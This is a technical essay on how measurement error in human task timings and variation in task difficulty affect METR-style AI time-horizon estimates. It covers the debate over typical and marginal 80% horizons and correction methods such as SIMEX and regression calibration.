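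How an analyst handles these tasks changes the apparent spread. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench problems that no system solved, which removes some of the hardest tasks and makes the spread look narrower. Nguyen and Fithian plot an average that combines the AI results with their model's prediction for a task of that length. When the results carry little information, this average stays close to the curve, so the plotted points scatter less than the real difficulties. Moss estimates the spread and the individual difficulties together, which in principle keeps most of the sampling error out of his 2.4.

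### Correcting R² for unreliable measurements

Noise in either variable lowers R². Kelly gives the correction in terms of correlations, and squaring it gives

corrected R² = observed R² / (reliability of lengths × reliability of difficulties)

The formula assumes that the two sets of errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Liu and colleagues' R² of 0.81 comes from METR's older suite, which had fewer expert estimates, so the reliability of its recorded lengths was probably about 0.97. Correcting for that alone raises R² to 0.84. If the difficulties also have a reliability of 0.97, R² rises to 0.86. The corresponding multiplier falls from 4.3 to 3.7 with the first correction and to 3.3 with both. A small change in a high R² can change the spread a good deal, because the spread depends on the unexplained variance.

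The correction is larger where task lengths vary less. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, difficulty accounted for about 18% of the variance in log human time, and the log times had a standard deviation of about 1.2. If each human time were as noisy as a single METR baseline, the reliability would be 0.58, and the correction would raise R² from about 0.18 to 0.31. Timing noise of that size would therefore explain some, though not most, of why difficulty and human time are only weakly related on those benchmarks.

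A corrected R² above 1 means that the assumed reliability is too low. The example suite has an observed R² of 0.79, so the reliability of the lengths can't be below 0.79 and ω² can't exceed 1.89. Regressing in both directions gives the same limit.

### A worked split of METR's residual

The split below is an illustrative calculation from Moss's spread and Barry's error figures, and neither of them reported it. It subtracts the average length error from the total.

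Of the 228 tasks, 66 (about 29%) have expert estimates. Another 66 are SWAA tasks, which Barry treats as free of noise because METR timed them differently and they have almost no effect on his results. That leaves 96 tasks with ordinary baselines, including the five RE-Bench tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a task typically has about four human attempts. Roughly half of human attempts succeed, so two successful baselines per task is a reasonable starting point.

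| Tasks | Number | Error variance per task | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Other timed tasks, two baselines each | 96 | 0.78²/2 = 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Expert estimates | 66 | 1.05² = 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Whole suite | 228 | | 0.45 |

Error in the task lengths accounts for 0.45 of the total variance of 2.4, or about a fifth. Subtracting it leaves a variance of 1.95, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.40 and a multiplier of 4.0. Correcting the slope as well lowers the multiplier to 3.7. Over two thirds of the length error comes from the expert estimates, although they cover fewer than a third of the tasks.

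The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, roughly normal and classical, that Barry's two figures apply to every task of the relevant kind, and that the 2.4 contains no sampling error. The slope correction also assumes that log recorded lengths have a standard deviation of 3. The next table shows the results when the less certain inputs are changed.

| Change | Average length error | Share of 2.4 | Multiplier after subtraction | With slope correction |
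|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 19% | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Four baselines per timed task | 0.38 | 16% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| One baseline per timed task | 0.58 | 24% | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| SWAA tasks as noisy as the average of three baselines | 0.51 | 21% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Estimates with a standard deviation of 1.3 | 0.62 | 26% | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| One baseline per timed task, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1.3 | 0.75 | 31% | 3.6 | 3.2 |

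None of these changes brings the multiplier below 3. If the errors in the expert estimates are Berkson, they don't flatten the slope, and the answer lies between the last two columns. Changing the standard deviation of log recorded lengths from 3 to 2.5 lowers the corrected multiplier in the first row only from 3.7 to 3.6.

The total of 2.4 may matter more than any of these inputs, because it covers the whole suite, including the very short tasks, which are unusually easy. Without the SWAA tasks, the average length error is 0.63. If the naive multiplier for the remaining tasks were 4.0 instead of 4.7, length error would be a third of their residual variance, and subtracting it would leave a multiplier of 3.1. The 4.0 is a guess, but anyone with Moss's code could calculate the actual figure.

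For the tasks with expert estimates, the error variance of 1.10 is 46% of 2.4. With the pessimistic standard deviation of 1.3, the error variance rises to 1.7 and the share to 70%. These shares assume that these tasks have the same total residual as the rest of the suite. If they have the same genuine heterogeneity instead, their total must be larger, and the shares fall to 36% and 49%. In either case, length error is a large part of the residual for these tasks, which include most of the tasks lasting eight hours or more.

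This suggests a check that needs no new human timings. An analyst could fit a separate spread to the 66 tasks with expert estimates and to the 96 timed tasks. If genuine heterogeneity is the same in both groups, the naive multiplier should be about 5.7 for the estimated tasks and 4.5 for the timed ones. The test would be weak, because a difference of this size is only about 1.3 times its standard error at these sample sizes. The estimated tasks are also longer, which could affect their spread in other ways.

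Errors in task length would have to be much larger than Barry's figures to account for the whole residual. With an error variance of 2.4, 80% of recorded times would fall within a factor of 7 of the true time, or a factor of 6 after correcting the slope. Barry's corresponding factors are 2.7 for a single baseline and 3.8 for an expert estimate. If the SWAA times are accurate, the other tasks would need even larger errors.

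Biases that repeated timings don't reveal could still account for part of the remaining 1.95. To account for all of it, a bias that affected half the tasks would have to make their recorded times wrong by a factor of about 16 relative to the other half. The times of METR's contractors and the repository maintainers differed by about that factor on some issues, but METR aims to use only people who are new to the code for its suite.

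## What the two kinds of spread do to success curves and time horizons

The claim that an AI system succeeds on 80% of 20-minute tasks can refer to three different success rates. Real differences in task difficulty and measurement error in task lengths affect these rates differently.

| Success rate | Tasks it covers | What makes their difficulty vary |
|---|---|---|
| On a typical task | A task of exactly average difficulty for its true length | Nothing |
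| On a random task of a given true length | All tasks that typically take skilled people that long | Genuine heterogeneity |
| On a random task of a given recorded length | All tasks that a benchmark labels with that time | Genuine heterogeneity and length error |

The length at which the first rate reaches 80% is the *typical* 80% horizon. The second and third rates give *marginal* horizons, because each averages over many tasks. Moss, who introduced both terms in this debate, didn't need to distinguish the second rate from the third because he treated recorded lengths as exact.

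Someone deciding which jobs to give an AI system usually wants the second rate, since the errors in METR's timings don't affect their own jobs. But they rarely know a job's true length either. If they guess two hours, that guess has its own error, and the success rate they should expect depends on the size of that error.

Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon using the third rate, which equals the second in their model because they assume that the human times are well measured.

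### How averaging flattens a success curve

Suppose that difficulty is measured on the log-time scale (b = 1) and that a system's chance of solving a single task is

probability of success = logistic(κ(log h − θ))

Here κ is the slope of the curve when a task's difficulty is known exactly. Suppose a system with κ = 1.25 solves the typical task of a certain length 80% of the time. It solves a task of the same length 41% of the time if that task is as hard as a typical one four times longer, and 96% of the time if it is as easy as a typical one four times shorter. The success rate is 39 percentage points lower for the hard task but only 16 points higher for the easy one, because it can't rise above 100%. The average of the two rates is 69%.

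At the 50% horizon, the losses and gains cancel. At longer task lengths, the effect reverses, and a random task is more likely to be solved than one of typical difficulty. The average curve is therefore flatter, but it still crosses 50% at the same task length.

Averaging over a normal distribution of difficulties requires an integral that *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) describes as analytically intractable. A common approximation replaces the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve that is equally steep at the centre. Averaging a normal curve over a normal spread gives another normal curve, only flatter, and converting back to a logistic curve gives

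average success ≈ logistic(κ(log h − log time)/√(1 + πκ²v/8))

where v is the variance of difficulty among the tasks being averaged. The slope of the average curve, β, then follows a simple rule:

1/β² ≈ 1/κ² + 0.39 × v

For the spreads considered here, the simple formula is accurate to about one percentage point. A method that uses a weighted mixture of several normal curves is more exact, and *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution* (Pirjol, 2026) lists points at which the integral has an exact value.

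The next table applies this to a system with κ = 1.25 and a 50% horizon of two hours. It uses the variances from the worked example that splits METR's residual variance, with 1.95 for real differences in task difficulty and 0.45 for length error. It also assumes that recorded lengths near two hours are correct on average, which is reasonable only for lengths in the middle of a suite's range.

| Task length | Typical task | Random task, true length | Random task, recorded length |
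|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 94% | 93% |
| 15 minutes | 93% | 85% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 64% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 15% | 24% | 25% |
| 80% horizon | 40 minutes | 23 minutes | 21 minutes |

The slope falls from 1.25 to 0.84 and then to about 0.8. The last column therefore describes the system from the first worked example of METR's formula, which has a 50% horizon of two hours, a slope of 0.8 and an 80% horizon of 21 minutes.

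Real differences between tasks lower the 80% horizon from 40 minutes to 23, and length error lowers it further to 21. If tasks of equal true length were all equally hard, the same length error would lower the horizon from 40 minutes to 34. Length error has less effect when the real spread is already large, because the variances add inside a square root. If every length were an expert estimate, with an error variance of 1.10, the horizon with both kinds of spread would be 18 minutes instead of 21.

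The formula assumes normal errors, but the human times may not be close to normal. Korenblit, a data science student who commented on Moss's post, reports that METR's public repository contains the individual human runs. If so, outsiders can check Barry's noise estimate after all. Korenblit found that the times for a given task are skewed towards slow attempts and have much heavier tails than a normal distribution (an excess kurtosis of 8.2). Heavy tails mean that more of the variance comes from a few very large errors. Length error would then probably lower the 80% horizon by less than the table suggests, and lower the horizons at higher success rates, such as 95% or 99%, by more.

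Medical statisticians know this flattening well, because trial patients are grouped by treatment centre much as AI attempts are grouped by task. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* explains that a treatment's odds ratio is generally closer to 1 (no effect) when averaged over all centres than when comparing patients within the same centre. The difference grows as the centres become less alike. Both odds ratios are correct, but they measure different things, and the same is true of the typical and marginal horizons.

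### Which way the errors push each horizon

Averaging alone does not change the 50% horizon. Errors in task length can still bias it, because the longest recorded lengths in a suite tend to be overestimates.

Suppose the lengths in a suite have a geometric mean of 10 minutes and a reliability of 0.95, with classical errors. A system with a true 50% horizon of 12 hours will appear to have one of about 15 hours, because tasks recorded at 15 hours take about 12 on average. A system with a true horizon of 10 minutes is unaffected, and one with a true horizon of 1 minute appears to have a horizon of 53 seconds. The bias would be larger at the top of METR's suite, because the recorded lengths of most of the longest tasks are expert estimates. If the errors in those estimates are Berkson, this particular bias disappears.

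A flatter curve can also raise a strong system's 50% horizon. METR's original fitting code included a penalty on steep slopes, which inadvertently made every curve slightly too shallow, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak systems, raise those of strong ones, and lower the 80% horizons of nearly all systems. When METR removed it in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%.

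A strong system solves most of the tasks in the suite. A flatter curve predicts more failures on the short tasks, so to match the observed number of successes, the fit must move the whole curve towards longer tasks. Few results constrain it there, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. For a weak system, which fails most tasks, the same adjustment moves the curve towards shorter tasks.

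Some of the flatness in METR's curves comes from AI systems occasionally failing tasks that should be trivial for them, rather than from the spread in difficulty. A logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so it can fit them only by becoming shallower everywhere. In Barry's analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. He then changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

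An analyst can't subtract the effect of a known spread from METR's slope and treat the remainder as the slope for a single task, because some of the remainder comes from mistakes on easy tasks.

Barry expects length error to bias the 80% horizon downward. An 8-hour task recorded as 20 minutes adds failures where the system should nearly always succeed, and those failures pull the 80% point down. A 20-minute task recorded as 8 hours adds unexpected successes, but these mostly affect the 50% point.

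The strongest systems' 80% horizons may not be biased downward. They are also well above the middle of the suite, where recorded lengths tend to be too long, which pushes them up. In the 12-hour example, the two effects roughly cancel if κ and the variances match the table. Barry's noise corrections for Opus 4.6 are consistent with a close balance. They raise the 80% horizon under most of the curve shapes he tried but lower it slightly when all systems share one slope.

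### The dispute over METR's 80% horizons

Moss's post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claimed that METR's 80% horizons overstate what AI systems can do by roughly a factor of ten. He argued that METR doesn't model how difficulty varies among tasks of equal length, so its figures must describe a task of typical difficulty. He thought the marginal horizon mattered more in practice, and it was far shorter in his model.

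| System | Moss, typical | Moss, marginal | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.1 minutes | 0.8 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Latest system in the original post (probably Claude Opus 4.5) | About 110 minutes | 5 minutes | 42 minutes |

Kwa, who read the second row's figures from Moss's plots, replied that METR's method is closer to marginal. METR fits its curve near one hour to every attempt at every task recorded at about that length, including unusually hard and unusually easy ones. METR couldn't have calculated a typical horizon because it never estimates the average difficulty of tasks at each length.

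Barry agreed. An analyst who gives each task its own difficulty has to average over those difficulties to predict success on a random task. METR's model has no separate difficulty term for each task, so its fitted slope already reflects the variation in difficulty. He added that an analyst who lets discrimination vary by task, as Moss does, must average over that too.

Moss withdrew his claim that METR reports the typical horizon. He also doubted that METR reports the marginal horizon, because that requires integrating over the task effects, which METR never does. He suggested that METR's horizon might be something else.

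Kwa and Barry's argument is stronger. The integral is needed only to get the average curve from curves for individual tasks, and an analyst can instead fit the average directly. *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* makes the same point about patients grouped in clusters: ordinary maximum likelihood can fit the marginal model while ignoring the clusters. METR's procedure is close to this, except for the weights it gives to task families.

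A logistic curve might still fit the average poorly, but Barry's other results suggest that this makes little difference to the 80% horizon. His local regression estimates success at each length from the results on tasks of similar recorded length, without assuming a logistic shape. His published corrections imply that the uncorrected 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 67 minutes with this method and 70 minutes with METR's.

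METR's horizon is therefore approximately marginal, but for recorded task length rather than true length. Kwa's reply implies that the 80% horizons follow the same order as the columns of the success table. Removing the noise in the human times would raise METR's 80% horizon to the marginal one, and also removing the real differences between tasks would raise it further, to the typical one. Kwa thinks METR should aim for the marginal horizon.

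Moss's marginal horizon should be close to METR's figure. His task spread includes length error, so averaging over it gives the chance of success on a random task of a given recorded length, which METR's curve also estimates from the same data. But his marginal figures are about 8 and 19 times shorter than METR's.

Barry also described his own Bayesian model, which averages over task difficulty as Moss's does. For recent leading systems, its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were shorter than METR's. Barry defined the horizon using only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, and he handled the expert estimates separately.

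Removing the noisier estimates probably explains only a small part of the doubling. In the example system, removing all length error raised the 80% horizon by about a tenth. Barry suspected that his choice of data caused some of the increase, because his 50% horizons were often higher too. His calculation leaves out tasks that nobody completed, which may also be hard for AI systems. He made the comparison on the older task suite, and most of the differences were within the uncertainty.

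### Whether task spread can explain a tenfold gap

Moss's residual spread, a factor of 4.7 per standard deviation, puts a limit on how far apart the typical and marginal horizons can be. The gap is widest when the curve for a single task is a step, so that the system always solves tasks below a certain difficulty and always fails those above it. Its typical 80% horizon is then the same as its 50% horizon. To solve 80% of the tasks at some length, it needs 80% of them to fall below the step. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the marginal horizon is shorter by a factor of

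exp(0.84 × ln 4.7) = 3.7

Real success curves are gentler than a step, so there is some distance between the 50% and 80% points even for a single task, and the spread adds less than it would with a step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, gives a roughly fivefold ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so METR's 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests a 50% horizon of around an hour. With a 50% horizon of one hour, Moss's typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes implies a single-task slope of 1.33. Averaging over his spread then gives a marginal 80% horizon of about 11 minutes, 1.9 times shorter than the typical one.

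Moss's figure was 0.8 minutes, which is 26 times shorter. The ratio for the later system is 22. Most of the gap must come from something other than the task spread.

Moss pooled expert estimates with the measured times, which may be why the spread is as wide as 4.7. Pooling can't explain the gap, though, because the gap is too large even for a spread of 4.7.

Moss pointed to the residuals, which include a sizeable group of tasks that are as hard as tasks 22 times longer. Under a normal distribution, only about 2% of tasks would be that hard, and even if the system failed all of them, its average success would fall by about two percentage points. The true distribution could have a different shape, but for any symmetrical, single-peaked distribution with the same standard deviation, the limit rises only from 3.7 to 5.0. The distribution in Moss's calculation should be symmetrical, since he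 reports that the typical and marginal definitions agree exactly at 50%.

Task-specific discrimination is another possible explanation. On a task with very low discrimination, a system's success rate stays near 50% however easy the task is, so a group of such tasks would keep average success below 80% even at short lengths. Suppose the log of discrimination is normally distributed and unrelated to difficulty. If one standard deviation multiplies discrimination by 2.7, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's marginal horizon falls from 11 minutes to about 8. Even if one standard deviation multiplied it by 20, average success on 0.8-minute tasks would still be about 85%. Variation in discrimination could widen the gap, but on these assumptions it can't account for a 26-fold one.

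Kwa wrote that he wasn't sure why Moss's marginal horizon was so short, and none of the three traced the remaining gap to a particular step in the calculation. Until someone does, 0.8 minutes shouldn't be used as an estimate of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet can do. Moss is right, more generally, that a system that solves the typical 20-minute task 80% of the time will solve fewer than 80% of all 20-minute tasks.

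The choice of definition matters less for forecasts. If it changes every system's horizon by the same factor, it shifts the forecast date by the time the horizon takes to grow by that factor. Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, so a 26-fold gap is 4.7 doublings, or about 20 months. His forecasts of when the 80% horizon will reach one month, assuming steady exponential growth, are also 20 months apart, at February 2029 for the typical definition and October 2030 for the marginal one. A 1.9-fold gap would delay the date by only about 4 months.

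### What a flattened curve can't show about failures within a task

Some researchers use success curves to study how AI systems fail as well as how often. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. The success rate would then halve with every fixed increase in task length. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than this on long tasks, and Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. For example, a system might work more reliably once it gets past confusing early steps.

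Zhao shows that a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve without any such improvement. Suppose half the tasks at every length have a constant failure rate that halves the chance of success every hour, and the other half have a constant rate that halves it every ten hours. Average success falls from 100% at zero length to 72% at one hour, a relative loss of 28%. Between 10 and 11 hours, it falls from 25.0% to 23.4%, a relative loss of only 7%. The failure rate appears to have fallen by three quarters, even though it is constant within every task, because almost all of the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

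Zhao proves that this works for any curve of METR's form whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. In METR's current suite, 19 of the 20 systems with enough data have fitted curves that meet this condition. The same curves are compatible with failure rates that rise during a task, if tasks differ enough. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they all predict exactly the same curve.

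How often two runs of the same task both succeed shows how much a system's chances differ between tasks of the same recorded length, which the average success rate can't show. At the system's 50% horizon, two independent runs will both succeed 25% of the time if the system has an even chance on every task, and 50% of the time if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. For the example system with κ = 1.25 and a total difficulty variance of 2.4, both runs will succeed 35% of the time.

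Zhao uses the chance of succeeding twice on the same task to test whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice is as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long, because the total risk is the same. The curve for two successes then lies one doubling of task length to the left of the curve for one. A larger distance would point to a falling failure rate, and a shorter distance to a rising one.

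Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that failure rates fall within tasks, because none of the main analyses gave a 95% interval entirely above one doubling. For the five strongest systems in the older suite, the intervals were entirely below one, even when he compared only runs from different batches to guard against faults shared by runs launched together. In the current suite, nine of the ten strongest systems had intervals below one when he used all tasks, but none did when he used only tasks with measured human times.

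These results depend on strong assumptions. Zhao assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, and that the distribution of task difficulty, apart from the effect of length, is the same for short and long tasks. The results also require a failure rate within a task to mean the same thing as a difference between tasks of different lengths, but no task in the data appears at more than one length. If the two don't mean the same thing, a distance below one doubling may only show that difficulty for AI systems grows faster than human time. Zhao proposes testing this by running AI systems on shortened versions of the same task.

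Repeated runs can't separate real differences in task difficulty from errors in measured task length either, because a mistimed task and an unusually hard one produce the same agreement between runs.

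## Methods that correct for length error, and what they found

An analyst who knows roughly how large the timing errors are can estimate what the results would have been without them. Barry has tried two corrections on METR's data, a cap on the longest lengths and a simulation method called SIMEX. Both lower the 50% horizons of the strongest systems, but as he used them, neither estimates the genuine heterogeneity, σ². Regression calibration and a joint model of timings and AI results can estimate it, but they require more assumptions.

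### Capping the longest lengths

The simplest correction caps task lengths, because the longest recorded lengths are the most likely to be overestimates. In his March 2026 analysis for METR, Barry lowered every length above eight hours to eight hours and refitted the curves. The 50% horizons of recent systems fell by 10–15%. Those of older systems changed less, as did the 80% horizons.

The cap changes at most 26 of the 228 task lengths, because the suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and five of those, the RE-Bench tasks, are already set at exactly eight hours.

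Barry expected the horizons to fall, since shorter task lengths almost automatically shorten the horizons. He found it more informative that some systems' 50% horizons stayed above eight hours, which suggests that the long horizons aren't due to a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated. The exact values above eight hours mean little, though, because they are extrapolated from the fitted curve past the longest task in the capped suite.

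Capping corrects only overestimates, and only at the top of the range. Barry notes that a two-hour task recorded as six hours would keep its error. A task that really takes 24 hours would gain an error, because its new length of eight hours would make it look as hard as a typical task three times as long. If many long tasks are correctly labelled, capping will therefore widen the naive residual spread.

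### SIMEX

Cook and Stefanski (1994), in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models*, introduced a method that adds more error to the data to learn what the existing error has done. Stefanski and Cook (1993), in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, provide theoretical support for it. The analyst has to know the size and form of the existing error. The steps are:

1. Add random errors to the recorded log lengths, with a variance of λ times the existing error variance ω², and refit the model.
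2. Repeat this many times for each of several values of λ, and average the results for each value.
3. Fit a curve that relates the average result to λ.
4. Extend the curve back to λ = −1. The total error variance is (1 + λ)ω², so it is zero at that point.

The first step uses the logs of task lengths because timing errors are multiplicative. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* also suggests taking logs for errors of this kind.

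The last step is the weakest, because the analyst has no data with less error than the original. The table shows SIMEX applied to a straight line whose true slope is 1. Each estimate comes from extending a quadratic curve through the three slopes to its left.

| Reliability of recorded length | Slope, λ = 2 | Slope, λ = 1 | Slope, λ = 0 (original data) | SIMEX estimate, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
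| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

SIMEX recovers the true slope almost exactly when reliability is 0.9, but removes only half of the bias when reliability is 0.5, because the true relationship bends more sharply than a quadratic. *Estimation of the average treatment effect with variable selection and measurement error* notes that analysts typically don't know the exact shape of this relationship and have to approximate it.

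### Barry's SIMEX results

In his analysis for METR, Barry simulated noise using his own error figures for baselines and expert estimates, and added no noise to the SWAA tasks. He created 200 noisy datasets for each value of λ and assumed that the horizon changes exponentially with λ.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest system at the time, the corrected 50% horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the uncorrected figure. The corrected 80% horizon was 1 hour 16 minutes, 9% above the uncorrected figure. Length error made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems released before Claude Opus 4.5, but it consistently lowered the 80% horizons.

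Barry repeated the correction with other success curves. All the entries in the "before" column below except the first were calculated from his corrected horizons and percentage changes.

| Success curve | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon after | 50% horizon after, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12 hours | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) | 5 h 20 min |
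| Logistic, with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 1 h 25 min (+11%) | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, with one slope for all systems | 8.4 hours | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) | 5 h 13 min |

The correction changes the 50% horizon by very different percentages depending on the curve, but the corrected horizons are close together. The largest is 43% above the smallest before the correction and 15% above it afterwards. The corrected figure of roughly seven to eight hours is therefore more informative than the 36% reduction, which applies to only one way of fitting the curve.

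The shared slope probably changes the result so little because most of the other systems are weaker. Their success rates fall mainly over shorter tasks, which more often have measured times. Extra noise in the long tasks therefore flattens the shared slope less than Opus 4.6's own slope. A flatter slope raises a strong system's 50% horizon. If this is right, most of the 36% comes from the flattened slope rather than directly from long tasks with overestimated lengths.

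Prediction tests give a separate reason to prefer the shared slope. Barry left out one task family at a time and predicted its results with each curve, and the curve with a shared slope did best on both of his measures. Nguyen and Fithian found the same in their own tests, where it beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 scores. Both sets of tests use recorded lengths, so they don't show which corrected horizon is closest to the truth.

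The choice of tasks affects the estimates more than the choice of curve. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and using only those lowers the corrected 50% horizons to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. Barry found that the RE-Bench tasks, which are all public, accounted for almost all the difference. Opus 4.6 does unusually well on them. Its developer, Anthropic, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

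### How much weight the SIMEX figures can bear

In the analysis for METR, Barry says he can't rule out a reduction in the 50% horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60%. This range matches his simulations. When he added about as much noise as the data already contain, 95% of the results for Opus 4.6 lay between no change and a 150% increase. Reversing a 150% increase means dividing by 2.5, a 60% reduction.

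The range is wide because SIMEX corrects for the average effect of noise, while METR's suite contains one particular set of errors. Those errors may have raised the horizon by much more than the average effect, or not at all.

The size of the correction also depends on using an exponential curve. Barry's result implies that doubling the error variance raises the average 50% horizon by about 57%. Extending an exponential curve back to zero error gives a 36% reduction. A straight line through the same two points would give a 57% reduction, and a horizon of just over 5 hours.

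SIMEX also assumes that the errors are classical, which may be wrong for expert estimates. Berkson errors would not have flattened the slope, but the noise that SIMEX adds still would, so extending the curve back to λ = −1 would make the slope too steep. Most of the longest tasks have expert estimates, so the correction for Opus 4.6 could be too large.

Barry's simulated errors were independent and log-normal. Errors shared within a task family would make the result less certain, because they don't average out. If some errors are much larger than a log-normal distribution would predict, the analyst needs a different way of simulating them. *Nonparametric simulation extrapolation for measurement error models* (2021) extends SIMEX to errors that aren't normally distributed, but nobody has reported applying it to METR's data.

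The refitted model has to produce an estimate every time, but on some noisy datasets the curve from Barry's local regression never crossed 50%, so he could not calculate a corrected 50% horizon. The method did give a corrected 80% horizon of 1 hour 23 minutes.

These uncertainties are large, but so is the uncertainty from having few long tasks. METR (2026) puts the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 2.3 times the estimate, even with the enlarged suite. Barry found that horizons generally stayed within their published confidence intervals under reasonable changes to the analysis.

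### Applying SIMEX to the spread in difficulty

METR's success curve has no term for the spread in difficulty, so Barry's corrections don't estimate σ². An analyst could apply SIMEX to the equivalent-time multiplier instead. If the difficulties come from the AI results alone, they don't change when the analyst adds noise to the lengths, and each refit is a straight-line regression.

The table uses the example suite from the variance split, with a naive residual variance of 2.4, an average length error of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 3 in log recorded lengths. For simplicity, every task has the same error variance.

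| λ | Total length error variance | Equivalent-time multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 5.8 |
| 0 (original data) | 0.45 | 4.7 |
| −1 (extrapolated) | 0 | 3.7 |

For a straight-line model with classical errors, the square of the multiplier's logarithm is exactly a quadratic function of λ. The extrapolation can therefore be done without guessing the function's shape, and it gives the same 3.7 as the direct calculation. With real data, the extrapolation would be a useful check on the direct calculation, because the analyst could give each task its own error variance and keep the curve that Nguyen and Fithian found.

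### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each recorded length with the expected true length of tasks with that record. If true lengths and errors are normal on the log scale, the expected value is

expected t = m + r(x − m)

where m is the average log length in the suite and r is the reliability for that kind of measurement. The less reliable the measurement, the further the estimate moves towards the average.

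The table shows the expected true length of a task recorded at 16 hours. It assumes a suite with a geometric mean of 10 minutes and a variance of 8.55 in true log length, as in the previous example.

| Source of the recorded 16 hours | Reliability | Expected true length |
|---|---|---|
| Four successful baselines | 0.98 | 14.8 hours |
| One successful baseline | 0.93 | 11.8 hours |
| Expert estimate with classical error | 0.89 | 9.5 hours |

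A cap would assign eight hours to all three tasks, whereas calibration barely changes the well-measured one. But the calibrated length depends on which tasks the analyst treats as similar. In the earlier example, similar tasks averaged four hours and the expected true length was 7.7 hours. If the expert estimates have Berkson errors, they should not be calibrated.

If every task has the same reliability, r, replacing the lengths in a straight-line regression gives the same slope as dividing the naive slope by r. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) describes the division method, which requires only the naive slope, the variance of the recorded values and the error variance.

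Nab and Groenwold compared regression calibration with SIMEX on simulated medical data, giving both methods correct information about the size of the errors. The median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19.0% for SIMEX. The 95% confidence intervals from regression calibration contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the median coverage for SIMEX was 85%. SIMEX's coverage got worse with larger samples, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. With 10,000 people in a linear regression, only 53% of the SIMEX intervals contained the true value.

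SIMEX may still work on METR's suite as a whole. In Nab and Groenwold's linear simulations, it was biased when the reliability was below 0.8, and the whole suite's reliability is probably around 0.95. But the reliability is much lower among the long tasks alone, which determine the horizons of the strongest systems. In *Simulation Extrapolation*, Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues recommend regression calibration when the analyst can estimate expected true values reasonably well, and SIMEX when a computer can simulate the process that produces the errors.

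Calibration corrects the slope but leaves length error in the residual, because the true lengths still scatter around their expected values. It turns classical error into Berkson error. In the example suite, calibration raises the slope from 1 to 1.05 and lowers the multiplier from 4.7 to 4.4. The analyst must then subtract the variance from the remaining length error, 0.47 on the difficulty scale, from the residual variance of 2.4, which lowers the multiplier to 3.7.

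Calibration is only approximate for a success curve fitted to passes and failures. Nab and Groenwold explain that it works well when the errors are small or the predictor has a small to moderate effect. The approximation is therefore better for tasks with several baselines than for tasks with expert estimates.

Nab and Groenwold also show how to handle uncertainty in the error variance. In an example on blood pressure, they gave the variance a most likely value of 48, with limits of 37 and 59, and repeated the correction for many values drawn from that range. Regression calibration estimates rose steadily with the assumed variance, from 1.75 to 2.38. SIMEX estimates showed no clear pattern, because random variation in the simulations hid the effect. For METR's expert estimates, an analyst could do the same with standard deviations from 1.05 to 1.3.

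### Why random draws of task length must use the AI results

Regression calibration gives each task a single expected length without showing how uncertain that length is. Drawing many sets of plausible lengths at random and refitting the model to each set shows how much the results could vary, but it can flatten the slope again.

Suppose the true slope is 1, the true log lengths have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1.

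| Length used in the regression | Average fitted slope |
|---|---|
| Recorded length | 0.80 |
| Recorded length plus new random error of the same size | 0.67 |
| Expected true length | 1.00 |
| Plausible true length, drawn using the recorded length only | 0.80 |
| Plausible true length, drawn using the recorded length and the AI results | 1.00 |

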